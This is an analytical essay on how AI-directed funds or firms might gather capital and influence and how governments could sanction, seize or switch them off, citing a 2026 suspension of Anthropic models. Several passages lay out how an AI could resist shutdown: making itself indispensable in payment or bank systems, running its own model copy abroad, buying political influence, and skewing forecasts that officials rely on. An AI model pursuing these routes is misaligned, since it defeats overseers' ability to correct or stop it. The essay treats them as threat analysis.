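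Software that nobody owns can be even harder to sanction. In 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a set of programs that hide where cryptocurrency came from. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. It held that some of the programs weren't property because nobody could own or change them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The same reasoning might protect an AI that ran in such a program, but not its shares or bank deposits, which are plainly property.

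A government can also take over a company. In April 2022 Germany put Gazprom Germania, a gas business owned by Russia's state gas company, under the control of a German regulator. The Russian company remained the legal owner but no longer had any control. Germany nationalised the business that November. The German government used the same separation of ownership from control that makes AI-controlled capital possible.

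Seizing shares works better than forcing their sale. If an actor had to sell $1 trillion of shares and each dollar of selling lowered the market's value by $2, the total value of all listed companies would fall by $2 trillion, or 1.3%. A government would cause much less damage by leaving the shares unsold and appointing a new manager.

### Switching off the AI

The United States showed in June 2026 that it could also cut off access to the AI itself. On 12 June, Anthropic received a government letter barring all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

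Anthropic understood that the government issued the order because it was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards against misuse in hacking. The order had nothing to do with control of capital. Anthropic said the method it had seen found only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It complied but objected to the recall of a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It said governments should be able to block unsafe AI, but through a transparent process with a basis in law.

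The letter was an export control, a tool that usually restricts sales of goods and technology to other countries. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department often sends such letters privately to chip companies about particular customers, but had never sent one this broad.

The order's legal basis was uncertain. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had published three opinions between 2009 and 2014 in which remote use of software didn't count as an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department may not have had that power already. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

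After two weeks, on 26 June, the government let selected American organisations use Mythos again. The group comprised more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). At the same time, and perhaps in return, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to new models for testing and to assign research teams to the government's concerns.

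This is strong evidence that a government can stop a leading AI within hours if a company with a known address runs it and obeys. An AI-directed fund that rented Fable would have lost the model making its decisions on a Friday evening. But the order didn't require Anthropic to delete anything, and it left the company's other models running, so the fund could have switched to one of those or to a competitor's. The order wouldn't have affected an actor running its own copy of a model on computers in another country.

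Such an actor might have to use a weaker model. Breeden said that models anyone can download may be only four to eight months behind the best private ones, and that the length of the software tasks AI can complete has recently doubled about every four months. If both estimates are right, a fund that lost access to the best AI would be left with a model that can complete software tasks only a half to a quarter as long. The fund might lose its advantage over other investors, but it could still manage its portfolio. To stop it completely, a government would need to find its computers or freeze its money.

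### When a government can't or won't act

The exemption of 26 June suggests how an AI could become too important to shut down. Anthropic said the first organisations to get Mythos back operate and defend critical infrastructure. The government may have trusted them more than other users, but they were also the ones whose problems could hurt everyone else. If hospitals, power companies and banks all relied on a model for their daily operations, officials might hesitate to switch it off even for a weekend.

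How much protection this gives depends on what the AI does. A fund that loses its AI manager can hold its existing shares for a month without trading. A bank that can't approve loans without its AI would harm borrowers within days of losing it, and a payment company that can't check for fraud may have to close at once. An AI trying to avoid removal would therefore be more secure running a payment system than managing investments.

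A rich actor could also make sure that politicians didn't want to act. *Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how this might happen. It is mainly about a few people who control AI, though it acknowledges that many scenarios would involve both human and AI power.

Taxes are one way AI-directed companies could gain influence over governments. Governments now have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and educated people produce more and pay more tax. If AI did most of the work, that reason would weaken. Suppose a government collects $5 trillion a year and AI-directed companies pay 40% of it. Closing those companies would cost the government about $167 billion a month, so it would think carefully before doing so.

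AI-directed actors could also lobby. 80,000 Hours imagines AI that studies each member of Congress and offers money and superhuman help with re-election. An actor with $1 trillion that earned 4% a year would have $40 billion a year to spend, more than twice the total cost of the 2024 American federal elections, which was about $16 billion. American companies can't give money directly to candidates for federal office, but they can spend as much as they like on independent advertising, and LoPucki lists this among the rights that a company without human controllers would have.

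Money doesn't reliably win elections, though. Michael Bloomberg spent about $1 billion of his own fortune on his 2020 presidential campaign, and the only contest he won was in American Samoa. An actor would probably get more for its money by trying to influence technical rules that few voters follow, such as how regulators count shares held through swaps.

An AI might also influence what officials believe. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, a president wants to block a merger between two AI companies. A government council, whose AI runs on one of the merging companies' systems, forecasts economic collapse if he does, and the proposal is quietly dropped. Merger review seems especially vulnerable to this because it depends on predictions that outsiders can't easily check.

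80,000 Hours also gives the sceptics' case. AI may never become much more persuasive than people are now. Automated AI research may not give any developer a large lead. People who have power today, including voters and the media, will fight to keep it if they can tell what is happening. If people doubt that an AI will pursue the goals they give it, companies will use it less and ambitious politicians will be afraid to rely on it.

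The events of June support the sceptics, at least for now. The government cut off Anthropic's best models with a letter, even though investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May. Bove points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to avoid a long fight. Its wealth therefore made it easier to threaten. But an AI with something to hide would try not to provoke such a test, and might spend the years before anyone noticed it becoming useful to as many officials as possible.

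### Would one actor pull ahead of its rivals?

Even if governments did nothing, competitors might keep an AI-directed actor small. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has made this argument since 2008, when he debated the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky thought one AI project could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind. Hanson replied that progress mostly comes from many small improvements by different people and firms, who copy and trade with one another. Farming and industry both made the world economy grow much faster, and the gains from industry spread well beyond the firms and towns that started it. Hanson expects AI to spread similarly.

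The disagreement depends largely on how much of the progress one actor makes by itself. Suppose that everyone except the leader shares their discoveries, and that the leader's AI improves by 50% a year because it uses everyone's. If the leader makes 5% of the improvements, the others' AI improves by 47.5% a year, and after ten years the leader's is only 18% better. If the leader makes 60% of the improvements, the others' AI improves by 20% a year, and after ten years the leader's is more than nine times as good.

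Hanson's view fits most industries, in which no firm makes anything like 60% of the improvements. The short delay before downloadable models catch up also suggests that AI developers don't keep their discoveries to themselves for long. But this could change, according to 80,000 Hours, if one company were the first to have AI do its research. It might run the equivalent of millions of researchers while its rivals still had thousands, and could then make most of the world's progress in AI by itself, at least for a while. Hanson also expected AI to consist of many specialised parts from different suppliers, but a single general-purpose model can now write software, read contracts and analyse companies.

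### Cheap agents and better agents

Cheap AI agents could help small firms compete with large ones. Suppose a new fund manager needs 20 analysts who cost $200,000 a year each. With a 1% fee, the manager has to attract $400 million from clients just to pay them. If agents could do the same work for a total of $100,000 a year, $10 million would be enough. Thousands of people could start such a fund, and many would undercut an established manager's fees.

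Until now, large organisations have also needed many people's cooperation. 80,000 Hours says that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. With AI workers, a small group could attempt projects on that scale. This would help newcomers, but it would help established firms even more if they could afford better AI or had access to unreleased models.

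Better agents might also get better deals. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had language models bargain with one another over the prices of consumer goods. The stronger models generally got better prices for the people they represented, and some agents went over their buyers' budgets. The purchases were simulated and the models are now old, but the result is what one would expect. People with weaker agents might not realise how much they were losing.

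Small gains of this kind can add up. Suppose an actor's agents get 1% better terms on every deal, and the actor reinvests all its capital four times a year. Its wealth would then grow about four percentage points a year faster than everyone else's. If it started with $1 trillion, it would own half of the world's household wealth after around 156 years. If it reinvested its capital 20 times a year, it would take about 31 years.

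Competition limits what even a perfect negotiator can win. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $110 for a machine that costs $100 to make. If there is only one seller, its AI agent might get nearly all of the $10 difference if it negotiates brilliantly. But if another seller would accept $102, the agent can't charge more than $102. People could also refuse to haggle with a better agent, or rent the same one. A lasting advantage in negotiation therefore needs both a better AI and customers with few alternatives, so it would be greatest in markets that are already concentrated.

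### If agents managed everything

If AI agents managed all the world's capital, luck alone would take a very long time to concentrate it in the hands of one agent. If 1,000 equally skilled managers started with equal amounts and each year did better or worse than average by about 10%, the luckiest would have about 1.5% of the total after a century.

Skill that lasts concentrates capital more than luck does. If one of these managers grew 25 percentage points a year faster than the others, it would have half the capital after 28 years. Clients moving their money to the best performer would speed this up, while price impact would slow it down.

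Several forces would keep the capital divided. Owners want different things, since a pensioner needs income while a university can wait 50 years, and careful owners wouldn't leave everything with one manager. Two AI managers might both gain from a merger but disagree on how to split the gains, or each might fear the other was hiding losses. Competition authorities could also block the merger, if they still functioned.

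AI managers might solve some of these problems better than people do. An agent could let another inspect its records, or even its code, to prove that it would keep a promise. Agents that trusted one another this way would have less need to merge, because they could work together under separate names. Sharing information freely might also give them much of the benefit of central ownership in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model.

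Capital is more likely to concentrate among the developers of the AI models than among the investment managers who use them. If 1,000 competing managers all rented their AI from three companies, those companies could raise their prices until they collected most of the profit from good investing. Each could also steer hundreds of managers with one update, even though clients would still have many firms to choose from.

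Even an actor that absorbed everyone else might not stay united. 80,000 Hours lists this as an obstacle to outgrowing the world, because a faction inside the winning country or company could later use the same method to outgrow the others. Human empires and companies have often split in this way. Copies of one AI with a single shared goal would have less reason to split, but copies that spent years managing different businesses, with different information and targets, might develop different goals.
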